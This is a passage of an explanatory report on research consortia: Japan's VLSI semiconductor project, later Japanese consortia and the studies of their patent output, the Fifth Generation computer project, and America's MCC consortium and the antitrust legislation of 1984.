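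The companies' greatest fear was that their know-how would leak to one another, so Tarui chose problems that all five shared and that were far from a finished product. Silicon crystals were an easy choice. All five companies bought their wafers, the thin silicon discs on which chips are made, from outside suppliers, so none had its own crystal research department to protect. The laboratory also worked on lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on the wafer, and on basic questions in processing and testing. It left out chip design that was close to a product, according to the museum's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*.

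Three of the laboratory's six teams worked on lithography, under leaders from Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba. Circuits were becoming too fine for ordinary light to print easily, and a beam of electrons can draw much finer lines. Each team designed its own electron-beam machine. They spent the first two years building an experimental version, then compared results and used what they learned to build a second one. The teams exchanged ideas freely but did not have to agree on a single design. Tarui deliberately had three teams work on the same problem because nobody yet knew which design would work best.

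Every team included people from several companies, although most came from the leader's company. Tarui chose the researchers himself. Companies commonly send their weaker engineers to joint projects, so he started with about 20 people he already knew, listed others with good records, and asked the companies to lend them. The project's fixed term helped, because companies knew when they would get their engineers back. All the researchers did return.

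The companies were still slow to trust each other. They argued over topics, budgets, staff and equipment, and choosing the research topics alone took about a year. "That confrontation looked like a quarrel," Nebashi recalled, but he let the arguments continue. He also left it to the companies to assess the people they had lent, so that nobody feared being forgotten by their own company.

Other arrangements made it hard for the teams to ignore each other. The planners deliberately included problems that concerned all six, such as wafer warping. About 40 researchers met once or twice a month to discuss recent results, and every Saturday all the research rooms were open to everyone. Nebashi turned his office into a bar. He said all he had done for four years was drink with the researchers as often as he could, listen to their complaints and try to deal with them.

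### What the companies held back, and what leaked anyway

The companies withheld knowledge mainly through the project's structure, keeping product design and nearly nine-tenths of the staff out of the joint laboratory. There is little evidence that they sent poor engineers or that the engineers kept silent once they arrived. But Sigurdson reports complaints from company insiders that the researchers had little or no support from their business departments, which would have made the results harder to use.

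Patents give some idea of how closely the researchers worked together. The association's members filed more than 1,000 applications, and about half came from people in the joint laboratory, who made up only a ninth of the staff. That share may overstate their contribution, because researchers building new machines usually have more to patent than engineers refining a production process, which companies often prefer to keep secret. Inventors from different companies shared only 16% of the applications. The rest came from individuals or from colleagues at the same company. Tarui conceded that 16% might look low but thought it showed significant interaction.

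Much of what the companies learned from each other never appeared in a patent. One participant later told a television interviewer that something one company took for granted could be news to another. An engineer might casually mention how his company had solved a problem, and a colleague from another company would realise that his own employer needed that solution. Mitsubishi, which people in the industry ranked among the weaker of the five, gained a great deal this way. Its engineers told Tanimitsu that they had learned where their company stood and which lines of research its rivals thought worth pursuing. Mitsubishi paid the same as the others and probably learned more than it taught, which is close to free riding, but the stronger companies could have expected this when they joined.

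Companies outside the project had less access. According to Sigurdson, the lithography equipment makers Nikon and Canon were paid for what they delivered but took no part in the discussions and had no right to the results. This policy was meant to prevent outsiders from making unjustified gains. Even so, about 50 suppliers worked with the project and learned a good deal from it. A chipmaker ordering a machine was normally vague about what it needed, for fear of revealing its methods. When five chipmakers ordered together, they could be frank, and one supplier said this made its job much easier. The suppliers could also sell the resulting machines to anyone, including chipmakers abroad.

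### What the project produced

By March 1980 the joint laboratory had built three kinds of electron-beam machine that could draw lines no wider than a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre). It had also found how carbon and oxygen cause defects in silicon crystals, and had improved methods of etching and testing chips. Tarui thought that Japan had caught up with IBM in semiconductor technology and moved ahead in electron-beam lithography. Critics complained that little of the work was original. He replied that originality had never been the aim, because a basic new idea takes five to ten years to prove and he had only four, with a full staff for only half of that time. The laboratory instead collected promising ideas from all five companies and tested them.

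The project's clearest commercial legacy was in production equipment. Engineers kept improving optical lithography, the printing of chips with light, which the project's planners had thought electron beams would have to replace in the 1980s. Electron beams were instead used mainly to draw the master patterns, or masks. The most important optical machine was the stepper, which projects a reduced image of the mask onto one small area of the wafer after another. Nikon developed a stepper with the project and introduced it in 1980, and Canon followed in 1983. GCA, an American company, had held about 90% of the market until then, and it later disappeared from the industry.

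Japanese equipment makers as a whole also advanced. American and other foreign suppliers' share of the Japanese market for chip-making equipment fell from 70% to 80% when the project began to about 50% in 1980, according to a congressional study that Sakakibara cites. Only one of the world's ten largest equipment makers was Japanese in 1980, but five were by 1990. Tanimitsu credits the project with much of this, which is plausible for steppers, since no single supplier could easily have paid for the prototypes or learned the needs of five customers at once. But building up Japanese suppliers was not the project's main aim, and it spent between a quarter and a third of its budget in the United States on the most advanced equipment then available.

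### Did the project win Japan the DRAM market?

Japan trailed the United States in 4K and 16K memory chips and took the lead at 64K. The Computer History Museum's *1978* attributes this lead to the project, which it says "leapfrogged Japan to a leadership position". In 2018 METI, MITI's successor, credited the project with the rise in Japan's share of the world semiconductor market from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988, and said that products using the project's results had earned more than 2.2 trillion yen in the five years from 1983. But the ministry was judging its own policy, and much else changed in those thirteen years.

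The dates alone make it doubtful that the joint laboratory was responsible for Japan's lead in 64K chips. The companies had wanted the project to aim at chips of 64K to 128K, but MITI insisted on one to two megabits, so the joint laboratory prepared for the megabit chip, two generations after 64K. Its clean room opened in December 1976, and its first electron-beam machines took two years to build. Better crystals and etching would help with any chip, but they arrived late for the 64K. The group laboratories worked closer to production and may have contributed more, but that would support the case for the subsidy, not for research shared between all five rivals. The joint laboratory more plausibly helped with the next generations, including 256K DRAMs, about 90% of which Japanese companies supplied at one time.

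NTT's programme is a more likely source of the 64K chip. It began a year earlier, had a 64K DRAM among its targets, and included Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, three of the five companies in the VLSI project. Kim (2000), in a study of the Japanese chip industry, found that NTT's laboratory had for years led the development of advanced chips and passed its technology on to NTT's suppliers. Ham and colleagues note that people later credited the two programmes together with Japan's recovery. Because three companies took part in both, it is very hard to say which programme produced what.

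The companies also had ideas and customers of their own. In 1974, two years before the project began, Kiyoo Ito of Hitachi invented a way of arranging memory cells to reduce electrical noise. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan counts it among the advances that put Japan ahead. According to the museum, Japanese electronics companies were already switching to Japanese chips in the mid-1970s, sharply reducing imports from the United States. Domestic computers had outsold foreign ones in Japan since 1968, so Japanese memory makers could count on large domestic buyers. Sigurdson adds that Japanese makers wasted fewer chips because they controlled quality well, and that they belonged to large electrical companies that could pay for new chip factories with money from other businesses.

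By Sakakibara's account, the project's yearly budget was two or three times what the five companies could otherwise have spent on semiconductor research. METI puts all government subsidies to the association and its members between 1973 and 1984 at no more than 0.3% to 0.5% of the companies' sales, but those sales included generators, household goods and many other products.

Mitsubishi offers the best evidence that the project changed what a company did. Most of its directors had made their careers in heavy electrical machinery and hesitated to approve chip-making equipment whose purpose they did not fully understand. A machine costing more than 10 million yen normally needed head office approval, but under the project, section heads in their twenties could order machines costing more than 100 million yen. Several participants told Tanimitsu that the company would not otherwise have bought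 them. Seeing competitors spend too also reassured the directors. These are recollections from one company that had more catching up to do than most, but they describe a specific way the project raised spending, which market shares alone cannot reveal.

Comparing members with outsiders is less helpful because MITI had chosen leading computer makers and excluded companies that mainly made consumer electronics. In 1995 each of the five members sold more chips than Matsushita, Sanyo, Oki, Sharp or Sony, according to figures that Ham and colleagues collected, but this may reflect how MITI chose them.

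The project therefore probably brought forward Japanese investment in chip research and helped equipment makers considerably. It may also have strengthened Japan's lead in DRAM during the 1980s, but there is only weak evidence that it created that lead, and even less that the joint laboratory did.

### Washington's view and its critics

American chipmakers attacked the project long before anyone could measure its results. In November 1977 Wilfred Corrigan, the president of Fairchild, called it an antitrust violation and complained that American companies had to compete with the whole of Japan. Charles Sporck of National Semiconductor warned in March 1978 that, if nothing was done, the American industry would surrender to Japan within ten or twelve years. A Japanese Finance Ministry official had worried about this reaction in 1975, when MITI first asked for the money. By 1980 a House trade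 subcommittee had commissioned a study of Japanese policy, *High Technology and Japanese Industrial Policy* (Gresser, 1980), which Gresser described as conceived "in the gloom of an emerging crisis".

Fransman thinks the conclusions of the congressional hearings sum up well what he calls foreigners' "conventional wisdom" about Japanese research projects. In his own history, however, Japanese companies had already narrowed the gap in computers and electronic devices considerably by 1976, with some help from earlier government policies. If so, anyone who simply compares Japan before and after the project credits it with progress that was already under way when it began.

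Sakakibara agreed with the Americans that the project had succeeded but gave other reasons. He thought the money was important but not overwhelming, and quoted the chairman of Texas Instruments, who said his company could afford such spending by itself. Sakakibara thought the joint laboratory mattered most, because people from rival companies talked to each other there every day. He gave the fullest early account of how the laboratory worked, but he relied heavily on the people who ran it and could not test his explanation against a comparable project without a joint laboratory.

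Scott Callon's *Divided Sun* (1995), a study of four Japanese technology consortia, was much more sceptical. It concluded that MITI's policy had been neither cooperative nor successful, though the VLSI project came closest to being an exception. *Questioning Japan's Miracle* (1997), MIT Technology Review's review of the book, reports that Callon attributed the companies' willingness to cooperate to their financial trouble, their fear of IBM and MITI's offer of large subsidies. His most striking examples of secrecy between companies come from a later supercomputer project, so they are not evidence of secrecy in the VLSI project.

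Callon and Sakakibara disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The common enemy and subsidy that Callon emphasizes can explain why the companies joined and stayed. They do not explain why engineers who were cold to each other at first ended up solving each other's problems. Sakakibara's details about staffing and research topics are more useful for that. Callon's explanation better shows why other governments might struggle to copy the result, since they could not recreate the circumstances even if they copied the laboratory.

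The participants had good reason not to boast during the trade dispute of the 1980s, and Tanimitsu writes that they first formally called the project a success at a reunion in March 1990. Nebashi told them that he had never heard anyone call it a failure. But Sigurdson found company insiders who thought that only the equipment makers had benefited, and that the chipmakers had gone along because companies don't refuse government money.

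Under American pressure, MITI announced in January 1980 that American companies could license all the project's patents, including those the state owned or shared. The pressure also made a second joint programme harder to defend, and progress in optical lithography made it less necessary. The joint laboratory closed in March 1980, and the five companies divided its equipment without a quarrel. The two group laboratories, where most of the staff had always worked, continued until 1986.

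## Japan's other research consortia

The VLSI project was atypical of Japanese research consortia. It cost about 70 billion yen, and its five members competed directly with one another. Branstetter and Sakakibara's *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002) reports an average budget of 9.6 billion yen, in 1990 prices, for consortia that began between 1980 and 1992, and a few very large projects raised that average. Two members of a typical consortium competed in only about a sixth of the product markets in which either was active.

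Sakakibara and Dodgson (2003), in *Strategic Research Partnerships*, count 237 government-sponsored consortia between 1959 and 1992, involving 1,171 companies. (Mariko Sakakibara, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, is not the Sakakibara who described the VLSI laboratory in 1983.) Members could write off research equipment quickly and paid less property tax on it. After the 1961 law on research associations, the government also cut its subsidies to individual companies, so a company that wanted a large research subsidy had to join a consortium even if it did not want to cooperate.

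### Did members produce more patents?

*Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997; journal version 1998) was the first large statistical study. It covered 195 projects, including 28 in chips and computers and 25 in food and drink. Branstetter and Sakakibara counted the American patents that each company obtained on applications made between 1983 and 1989, and tested whether companies in more consortia obtained more patents for the same research spending. They estimated that one extra project a year raised a company's patents per dollar of research by 4% to 8%.

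However, companies that join many consortia differ from those that join few, and may have patented more anyway. To address this, Branstetter and Sakakibara (1998), in *Supplemental Materials*, compared each company only with itself in other years and allowed for changes common to all companies in a given year. The gain in patenting fell to 2.3%, with a margin of error that just reaches zero, and the effect on research spending fell from 1.4% per project to 0.1%. Memberships changed slowly from year to year, which makes a real effect hard to detect by this method, but there is little sign that joining a consortium made a company spend more on research.

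For the 2002 study, officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each consortium's goals to classes of patents. This let Branstetter and Sakakibara count each company's patents in the consortium's field before, during and after the project, for the roughly 145 consortia with usable data. They counted Japanese applications and, as a check on quality, American patents, because a Japanese company would translate and rewrite an application for the American office only if the idea looked promising.

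Researchers estimated each consortium's effect by comparing its members with similar companies outside it. If members go from 20 patents a year to 30 while outsiders go from 20 to 27, the consortium is credited with three extra patents a year, not ten. Outsiders did patent more after a consortium began, either because the field was already growing or because they learned from the consortium's work.

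In one version of the comparison, members applied for about 60% more patents than outsiders in the year the consortium started, even after adjusting for their earlier patenting. Joint research could hardly have produced results so soon. It is more likely that companies joined when they were already expanding in the field. In a stricter version, which also compared each company with its own past, the gain was about 5%.

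The members' lead narrowed in the sixth to eighth years, when many consortia were ending, and then widened sharply. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies held back discoveries. Before 1990, patents directly from joint research usually belonged to the consortium, so a company with a good idea had reason to wait until the project ended and patent it alone. The companies may also have needed time to build on the joint work in their own laboratories. The data stop in 1994, so the figures for the ninth year onward cover only consortia that began by 1985, which may have been better projects.

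### Which consortia did better

Theory suggests that joint research pays best when members can easily use each other's findings and do not compete much in selling products. Branstetter and Sakakibara had no direct measure of spillovers. They assumed that spillovers were larger between companies that worked on similar technology, and measured similarity by comparing the companies' patents in each technical field:

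T = (sum of f_i × f_j) / √(sum of f_i² × sum of f_j²)

Here f_i and f_j are the numbers of patents that companies i and j hold in a field, and the sums run over all fields. If one company has eight patents in circuits and six in lithography, and another has six in circuits and eight in lithography, T is 96/100, or 0.96. If two companies have no field in common, T is zero. The average across consortia was 0.47.

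The table shows how this and other features of a consortium related to its members' patenting. The ratings of basic research, central control and industry mix came from a survey of managers and covered only 53 consortia.

| Feature of the consortium | Relation to members' patents |
|---|---|
| Members' technology more similar | More patents, in every test |
| Members compete in more product markets | Fewer patents in most tests, but no clear effect in the strictest |
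| Research more basic | More patents |
| Research more centralised | No clear effect |
| Members from a wider mix of industries | Fewer patents when tested alone, no clear effect alongside the other ratings |
| Larger budget | Very small effect |

In a test that used American patents, a one-standard-deviation increase in technological similarity was associated with roughly 14% more patents, and a one-standard-deviation increase in competition with about 8% fewer. Doubling the budget added only about 2%. Branstetter and Sakakibara take this as a sign that a consortium's design matters more than its budget, but they concede that poor spending data could produce the same result. They knew each consortium's total budget but not how members divided it, so they assumed equal shares.

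On average, it made no detectable difference whether a project had a central laboratory, how often researchers from different companies met or how tightly administrators controlled the work, though the survey's 53 consortia are too few to rule out an effect. This finding is relevant to the VLSI project, whose joint laboratory some observers thought essential.

Similar companies patented more when they worked together, but they did not necessarily spend more on research. Mariko Sakakibara (1999), in *Knowledge Sharing in Cooperative Research and Development*, followed 267 Japanese companies over 13 years. Those in consortia with technologically diverse members raised their research spending, while those whose partners had similar capabilities were more likely to cut it. Both findings can hold because companies with similar skills can save money by not duplicating each other's work, while companies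 with different skills have more to learn from each other and need research of their own to use what they learn.

### What the comparisons cannot rule out

The main doubt is whether consortia improved companies or attracted good ones. Ministries wanted strong companies in their projects, and companies with strong research were more likely to join. Comparing a company with its own past corrects for any advantage it always had, but not for a decision to expand in a field just as the consortium formed.

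Ministries also chose promising topics. Comparing members with outsiders corrects for this only if the outsiders were equally well placed to exploit those topics, but the ministries had probably already picked the best-placed companies.

A further problem is that members often ran parallel programmes of their own when they thought a consortium's technology had commercial potential, and Branstetter and Sakakibara could not measure this private research. Suppose a company's share of the joint budget is 100 million yen, and it spends another 100 million on the same subject at home. If its patents double, its research appears twice as productive in the calculation, although the company has only spent twice as much.

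Some errors may also understate the benefit, since outsiders may have learned from the consortium and patent counts don't measure the training of researchers. On balance, a gain of about 5% in patents is plausible, but the true gain could easily be zero.

### What the participants thought

Mariko Sakakibara also surveyed senior research managers whose companies had taken part, and received 398 responses. Managers gave more weight to sharing costs when the project was large or the members had similar capabilities, and more weight to learning from other members when their capabilities differed. Companies that joined mainly to learn were more likely to increase their own research spending.

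The managers valued the training of researchers and a greater awareness of research in general, but did not see commercial products as a main benefit. They rated the typical project a modest success and did not think consortia were critical to their companies' competitive position. Sakakibara likewise found no clear link between an industry's consortia and its competitiveness. The managers' opinions are subjective, but they are consistent with the small statistical effects, and managers could see benefits that never appeared in a patent.

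### The Fifth Generation computer

MITI's most ambitious computer project ran from 1982 to 1992. Its planners wanted a machine that could reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. They chose logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. For example, if the programmer enters who everyone's parents are and what a grandmother is, the computer can name a child's grandmothers. The machine was to divide its work among about a thousand processors, whereas most computers of the time carried out one instruction after another.

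MITI had hoped to spend about 100 billion yen, with contributions from companies, but the companies declined. The government paid for everything, on a budget of about 50 billion yen, according to Cusumano's *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (1989). Eight companies lent researchers, at the government's expense, to a new institute in Tokyo, which had 50 researchers at the start and 90 by 1989. Only Mitsubishi Electric, which was to build the hardware, showed much enthusiasm.

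The companies were reluctant because the research had no immediate commercial use and most of it took place in common laboratories with strict common targets. A company could not easily spend the money on its own research or get ahead of the others. In the VLSI project, by contrast, most of the staff had worked outside the joint laboratory.

The institute built a workstation for logic programming, then linked several together, and developed a programming language for parallel machines. Mitsubishi made the workstations. Many Japanese laboratories had one, but few researchers outside the project seemed to use them. Fujitsu developed a tool that used logic to find reusable pieces of software. In 1989 the hardware was one or two years behind schedule, and the researchers had made only limited progress towards software that could write programs.

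American experts who reviewed the work up to 1987 judged it more favorably. They thought Japan was at least equal to the United States in speech and image processing, translation and expert systems, and they praised the project's software engineering. They also worried that the project depended too heavily on logic programming and did not directly address neural networks, which today's leading AI systems rely on. The Fifth Generation's planners committed to one approach to AI, whereas the director of the VLSI laboratory had backed rival designs. Companies continued to explore other approaches to AI in their own laboratories.

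Odagiri and colleagues (1997) gave the Fifth Generation project a mixed evaluation in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*. They thought that a temporary institute staffed by borrowed researchers worked well in a country where researchers seldom changed employers, and that the project's most important achievement was spreading the knowledge it created. But combining different companies' expertise may have mattered less than in the VLSI project, and they doubted that the Fifth Generation could serve as a model for others.

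The Fifth Generation project did basic research, which was associated with more patents in the 2002 study, but it did not lead to a computer people wanted. The VLSI project had aimed to improve a product its members already sold, and each member could use the results in its next chip. The Fifth Generation's members would have had to develop the computer and also create a market for it.

### Joint software projects

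Japan's earlier joint software projects had mostly gone badly. Cusumano describes six that had ended by 1986:

| Project | Years | Funding, billion yen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Software Company | 1966–72 | 2 | No common programming language |
| Software packages | 1970–78 | 10 | 70 programs, little used |
| Pattern information processing | 1971–80 | 22 | Several commercial products |
| Software modules | 1973–76 | 3 | Little or nothing that customers wanted |
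| Software production technology | 1976–81 | 7.5 | About 20 separate tools, not widely used |
| Software maintenance | 1981–86 | 5 | Ten sets of tools, none good enough to distribute widely, but useful experience |

The Japan Software Company failed partly because its members' interests diverged. Hitachi, Fujitsu and NEC were supposed to develop a language that would let the same basic software run on all their computers. Hitachi and Fujitsu then decided to make their machines compatible with IBM's, while NEC kept a different design, so the companies no longer had much need for a common language.

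In the software production project, 17 companies chose the programming language PL/I because it seemed neutral between the languages that engineers and businesses already used. Few programmers adopted it. The companies also designed most of their tools for programs that ran in batches, just as programmers were switching to terminals that gave immediate results. After two years without progress, the managers let each company use the money to build what it needed.

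The pattern-processing project did better. Its main purpose was to help computers read Japanese characters, a problem every Japanese computer maker faced. Individual companies built the parts, and MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory combined them. Toshiba and Fujitsu later sold products based on the work, including machines that read addresses for the post office.

Cusumano concluded that none of the government-led software projects influenced practice nearly as much as companies' own programmes did. He was more hopeful about Sigma, a 25-billion-yen project to spread standard programming tools to small companies, but he wrote before it ended. At that time, about a dozen manufacturers were already making different versions of its operating system, which was meant to be common to all of them.

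### Chips and robots after the boom

When Japan's chip industry slumped in the 1990s, the government and companies turned again to the VLSI model. One of the new consortia, ASET, produced 246 patent applications in its first phase, but the industry showed little appreciation for its work, according to Fujimura's *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* (2009). Most of the results concerned chip-making equipment, but equipment makers had no direct part in the research, a problem that patent counts would not reveal.

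Two other consortia, MIRAI and Selete, occupied the same building but learned of each other's results only at open seminars and conferences. Both did similar research on a new insulating material for transistors. Selete's members continued to develop their own next-generation processes. One Selete engineer told Fujimura that the leading companies were ahead of the consortium and would use its processes only if their own failed. Fujimura thinks the VLSI project had an easier task, because engineers in the 1970s could improve one machine without considering every other step in making a chip. By the 1990s the steps depended on each other, and solving a problem required knowledge that companies wanted to keep secret.

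The evidence on robots is more favourable. *The Effect of Participation in Government Consortia on the R&D Productivity* (Lechevalier, Ikeda and Nishimura, 2008) studied 12 government consortia and judged patents by their quality as well as their number. Members' research became more productive, by 13% according to *Fact of the Week* (2019), a note from ITIF, an American technology think tank. The effect was much larger after the government redesigned its programmes in the late 1990s, and larger than the effect of collaborations that companies arranged themselves. The comparison with private collaborations helps show what government sponsorship adds to cooperation, although companies may take different kinds of problem to a government consortium.

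The redesign began with a project on humanoid robots, which met some of its technical goals but led to no commercial products. Later projects focused more on practical uses and included companies that might buy the robots. Some robot makers still stayed away, probably because they did not want to reveal what they knew. Hitachi and Toshiba each joined seven of the 17 government robot programmes between 1991 and 2005, while Toyota and Sony joined none.

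## MCC, U.S. Memories and the American cooperation laws

Japan's Fifth Generation project did not produce a computer that people wanted, but it frightened American companies into forming their own consortium. William Norris, who founded the computer maker Control Data, recruited his rivals by reminding them that Japan planned a machine that would imitate human thought. In 1982 ten computer and chip companies agreed to pool research in the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). MCC's leaders then lobbied for the law that Congress passed in 1984 to encourage joint research. In 1989, while Congress was considering whether to extend that law to production, some of the same companies tried to build a memory-chip factory together through a venture called U.S. Memories, but it never opened.

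### How MCC worked

MCC was a for-profit company whose members were its shareholders. Each founder paid a single fee of $500,000 and then subscribed to the research projects it wanted, according to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete*. Wright (1986), in *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, lists four research areas: computer architecture, chip packaging, software productivity, and computer-aided chip design. A company could pay for packaging research alone. Subscribers to a programme had first use of its results. Other companies could become associates for $25,000 a year. Associates received limited information about MCC's work but could not take part in the research until 1988.

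MCC's early members included Motorola, Digital Equipment, Honeywell and Harris (Multinational Monitor, 1984). By 1985 it had more than twenty shareholders, all but two of them among the 500 largest American companies. Most members were large enough to run their own laboratories, though supporters of joint research often said it would help companies too small to do research alone. *The Administration's Legislation* (Morron, 1985) repeats that argument. MCC's members hoped to avoid duplicating each other's work and to attempt projects that none of them would have started alone.

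Control Data estimated that putting $14 million into MCC would give it access, in the first three years, to research costing about $119 million, or $8.50 of research for every dollar it contributed. This ratio measures the cost of the research, which may be very different from its value to a member. A company that uses none of the results loses its contribution, even though other members shared the cost.

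The federal government contributed nothing to MCC at first, but Texas was generous. More than a hundred cities wanted to host MCC, and Austin won by offering twenty acres of university land and a $22 million building at a rent of $1 a year. Local banks also offered MCC's employees subsidised mortgages.

The Justice Department reviewed the plan at the end of 1982 and did not oppose it. This did not bind private plaintiffs, and in January 1983 Joseph Alioto, whose law firm was known for bringing antitrust cases, wrote to the chairmen of the member companies threatening to sue. The founders told Congress that many companies hesitated to join because they feared antitrust liability. MCC went ahead well before Congress changed the law. Later accounts often put the change in the law first. Texas Monthly wrote that Congress had to rewrite the antitrust laws to accommodate MCC's birth, and a 1992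 report from the National Academies Press counts MCC among the first ventures formed under the 1984 Act.

### The researchers the members kept at home

MCC's founders expected members to lend it researchers for several years. The researchers would then return and teach the new technology to their colleagues. But the members would not part with their best people. Bobby Inman, MCC's first chief executive and a former director of the National Security Agency, said that they offered him "the ones who could be spared". He kept turning candidates down and eventually hired about 90% of his researchers from outside the member companies.

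Yasuo Tarui had avoided the same problem at the VLSI project's joint laboratory by asking for engineers by name. But a large subsidy and a fixed end date had made the Japanese companies more willing to lend them.

MCC hired capable researchers from outside, but they had no company to return to, and some came from universities and knew little about industry. Werner was in charge of passing on the results of the computer-aided design programme from 1984 to 1990. In *He Built It, But They Didn't Come* (1994), he recalls that projects' goals often depended more on the researchers' own interests than on the members' most pressing problems. He also told *Texas Monthly* that members were reluctant to describe their problems in detail because their competitors might hear of them. So MCC's researchers often had to guess what the members needed.

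A subscription could not prevent this kind of free riding. Each member had a sensible reason to hold back, but doing so made the research they were all paying for less useful to everyone.

### Reports on a shelf

MCC regularly sent its members written reports, but Inman soon learned that people were not reading them. When someone did, it was often a junior employee with no influence over what the company made. David Gibson, who co-wrote a book about MCC, told Texas Monthly about one reader in Dallas whose company was paying millions of dollars for membership. The reader wanted to discuss a report with the researchers but could not get the travel money for two days in Austin.

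Members also sent the wrong visitors to MCC. Laszlo Belady, who ran MCC's software division, thought a company should send a development engineer, someone who turned research into products. Companies often sent researchers instead, and these researchers saw MCC as a competitor for their budgets. NCR, which made cash registers and computers, was an exception and regularly sent scientists to look for technology it could use.

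The worst mismatch was in the design programme, which was meant to write software to help engineers lay out chips with more than a million transistors. From 1985 to 1988, MCC wrote about 70% of this software in LISP, a programming language that let researchers build prototypes quickly and that many people expected to become standard. None of the members adopted LISP. Before MCC could recover, a new industry had begun selling design software, and the members no longer needed MCC's. Japan's software production project had made a similar mistake in the 1970s when it chose the programming language PL/I.

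The hardware division did better. Barry Whalen, who managed it from 1984 to 1989, had spent twenty years at the electronics company TRW. His group improved modules that hold several chips in one package, designed a more compact wiring board for them, and helped develop a way to bond chips to flexible plastic tape. Most members made or bought chips and could use such improvements in products they already sold. This may explain the division's success as much as Whalen's experience does.

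MCC also paid for research that few companies would have supported. In 1984 Doug Lenat left Stanford for MCC to start Cyc, an attempt to give a computer common sense by entering millions of facts that people take for granted. His team kept diaries of everyday activities, interviewed small children and looked through the Yellow Pages for the names of ordinary objects. Ten years later it was still unclear whether Cyc would work. It was the kind of long-term research that consortia are supposed to make possible, but it also suggests why members grew impatient, since a computer maker could not use the unfinished system in the next year's products.

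### Why the members left

In the first week of January 1987, Unisys, Allied-Signal and Lockheed said they would leave MCC at the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lockheed said it is leaving a high-tech consortium* (1987). MCC had been operating for only about three years. The Los Angeles Times' *Goals, Current Status of MCC's Programs* shows that by late 1986 the parallel-processing programme, which aimed to speed up computing by dividing work among many processors, had delivered only reports for members to review. Other programmes had delivered some software. Although the members had agreed to pay for long-term research, some evidently did not intend to wait long for results.

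A programme on superconductivity, the flow of electricity without resistance, lost members even faster. NCR paid $100,000 to become a founding member because it knew nothing about the subject and wanted to enter the field quickly. Just over a year later, NCR and five other founding members had left, according to The Scientist's *Defections Plague MCC's Superconductivity Venture*, and NCR officials admitted they had joined too hastily.

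Leonard Weisberg, a vice-president of Honeywell, said his company had spent more than $16 million in the early years and "didn't get anything for it". He complained that MCC's managers could not tell him what they expected to finish by the end of the year. In Werner's only slightly more favorable account from inside MCC, members had expected five or ten dollars' worth of research for each dollar they spent, and many felt they were not even getting their money back.

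The money confirms the disappointment. MCC's revenue fell from a peak of $70 million a year to about $40 million by 1994, and by then almost 40% of its budget came from government. Companies were therefore paying roughly $24 million, which agrees with Werner's report that private support had fallen to less than half its peak of more than $60 million. (Wright's figure of $600 million for the shareholders' total investment by 1986 must include promised future payments, because MCC never received anything like that much so early.)

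The quality of the research explains at most part of the decline. Several founding members had invested heavily in mainframes, the large central computers that businesses were abandoning for smaller machines, and had to cut costs everywhere. Gibson thought managers probably found it easier to cut MCC's budget than to dismiss a colleague down the hallway. Because members subscribed to projects separately, they could also cut back one project at a time without the embarrassment of leaving. But a company short of money normally keeps the research it values most, so the cuts still suggest that MCC's research was not what these members valued most.

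Inman's successor, Grant Dove, shortened the timetables of many projects and let researchers start their own companies with work that members didn't want. Katherine Hammer had written software that translated data from one database to another, but none of the members that had paid for the research wanted to sell it. She left to found Evolutionary Technologies, which sold $3.5 million of software in its first full year and twice that in its second. The company's sales were small compared with MCC's budget, but they show that members had passed over at least one good product.

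Craig Fields, who followed Dove, made such companies central to his strategy. He saw them as a source of income and a way to get mature products to the members, but researchers began to think more about starting businesses than about the members' needs. The lawsuit that came closest to destroying MCC was over trade secrets, not antitrust. It arose from a joint enterprise that MCC formed in 1992 with RTB Technology, a small outside company that stacked chips. The chipmaker Staktek sued both for using its secrets, and in 1994 a jury awarded more than $26 million in damages against MCC. MCC's lawyer had warned during the trial that such a sum would bankrupt the consortium, which settled for an undisclosed amount.

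Fields resigned, and the next chief executive, John McRary, closed the subsidiary that had backed the new companies. He hoped to return to the founders' plan of borrowing researchers from members, which was working successfully at SEMATECH, the chip-manufacturing consortium also in Austin. MCC never recovered its early importance, and its board voted in 2000 to dissolve it.

Nobody compared MCC's results with those of similar companies that stayed out, so the case against it rests on interviews and falling subscriptions. These are good evidence that members got less than they had hoped for, but they don't show whether the research was worth its cost to the country, since other companies may have gained from the people and ideas that left MCC.

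### Had antitrust law been blocking research?

In 1983, before any of these difficulties arose, MCC's supporters told Congress that the law was the chief obstacle to joint research. Inman and the founders appeared at almost every hearing on the subject. An assistant secretary of commerce testified that no major company's lawyers would let its chief executive risk treble damages and criminal penalties to pool research. Members of Congress added that Japan, Germany and France all permitted such cooperation.

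The hearings produced little evidence for this. Justice Department officials said that uncertainty about the law was discouraging useful ventures, but they could not give Congress a specific example. Lawrence Sullivan, a law professor, wrote to the Senate that nobody had shown antitrust law to be deterring worthwhile research ventures. Another law professor, Joseph Brodley, testified that the real deterrent was the difficulty of managing a joint venture. A National Science Foundation lawyer could identify only 21 joint ventures that companies had formed purely for research between 1977 and 1979, but either legal uncertainty or the difficulty of managing ventures could explain the low number.

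The courts had decided few cases about joint research. Supporters of a new law said this left companies unable to predict how a judge would treat them. The government's suit against the carmakers had ended in a settlement, which gave companies no guidance. But the shortage of cases also meant that courts had no record of punishing honest research ventures.

MCC was the best available example, and it supported both sides. Alioto's letter was a real threat and probably kept some companies away. But MCC still attracted large, well-advised companies before Congress gave it any protection, and its later troubles fit Brodley's diagnosis much better than the government's. The fair conclusion is that antitrust law may have discouraged some joint research, but nobody in 1983 could show that it had prevented much.

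Even fully solving the legal problem might not have done much for American innovation. Morron lists other explanations given for its decline, including inflation, taxes that left less money for risky investments, and erratic economic policy. The administration's 1983 bill was broader than the law that passed, with additional sections on patents and licensing.

Congress had little reason to wait for better evidence, because the proposal required no large subsidy and hardly anyone in industry objected. The House passed its version 417 to 0 in May 1984, and the Senate passed its own 97 to 0 in July. President Reagan signed the National Cooperative Research Act on 11 October.

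### What the 1984 Act provides

The U.S. Congress's *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984* defines a joint research venture broadly. Two or more companies may study a scientific question, develop basic engineering techniques, exchange research information, or build and test prototypes. They may also run a laboratory together, apply for patents and license the results.

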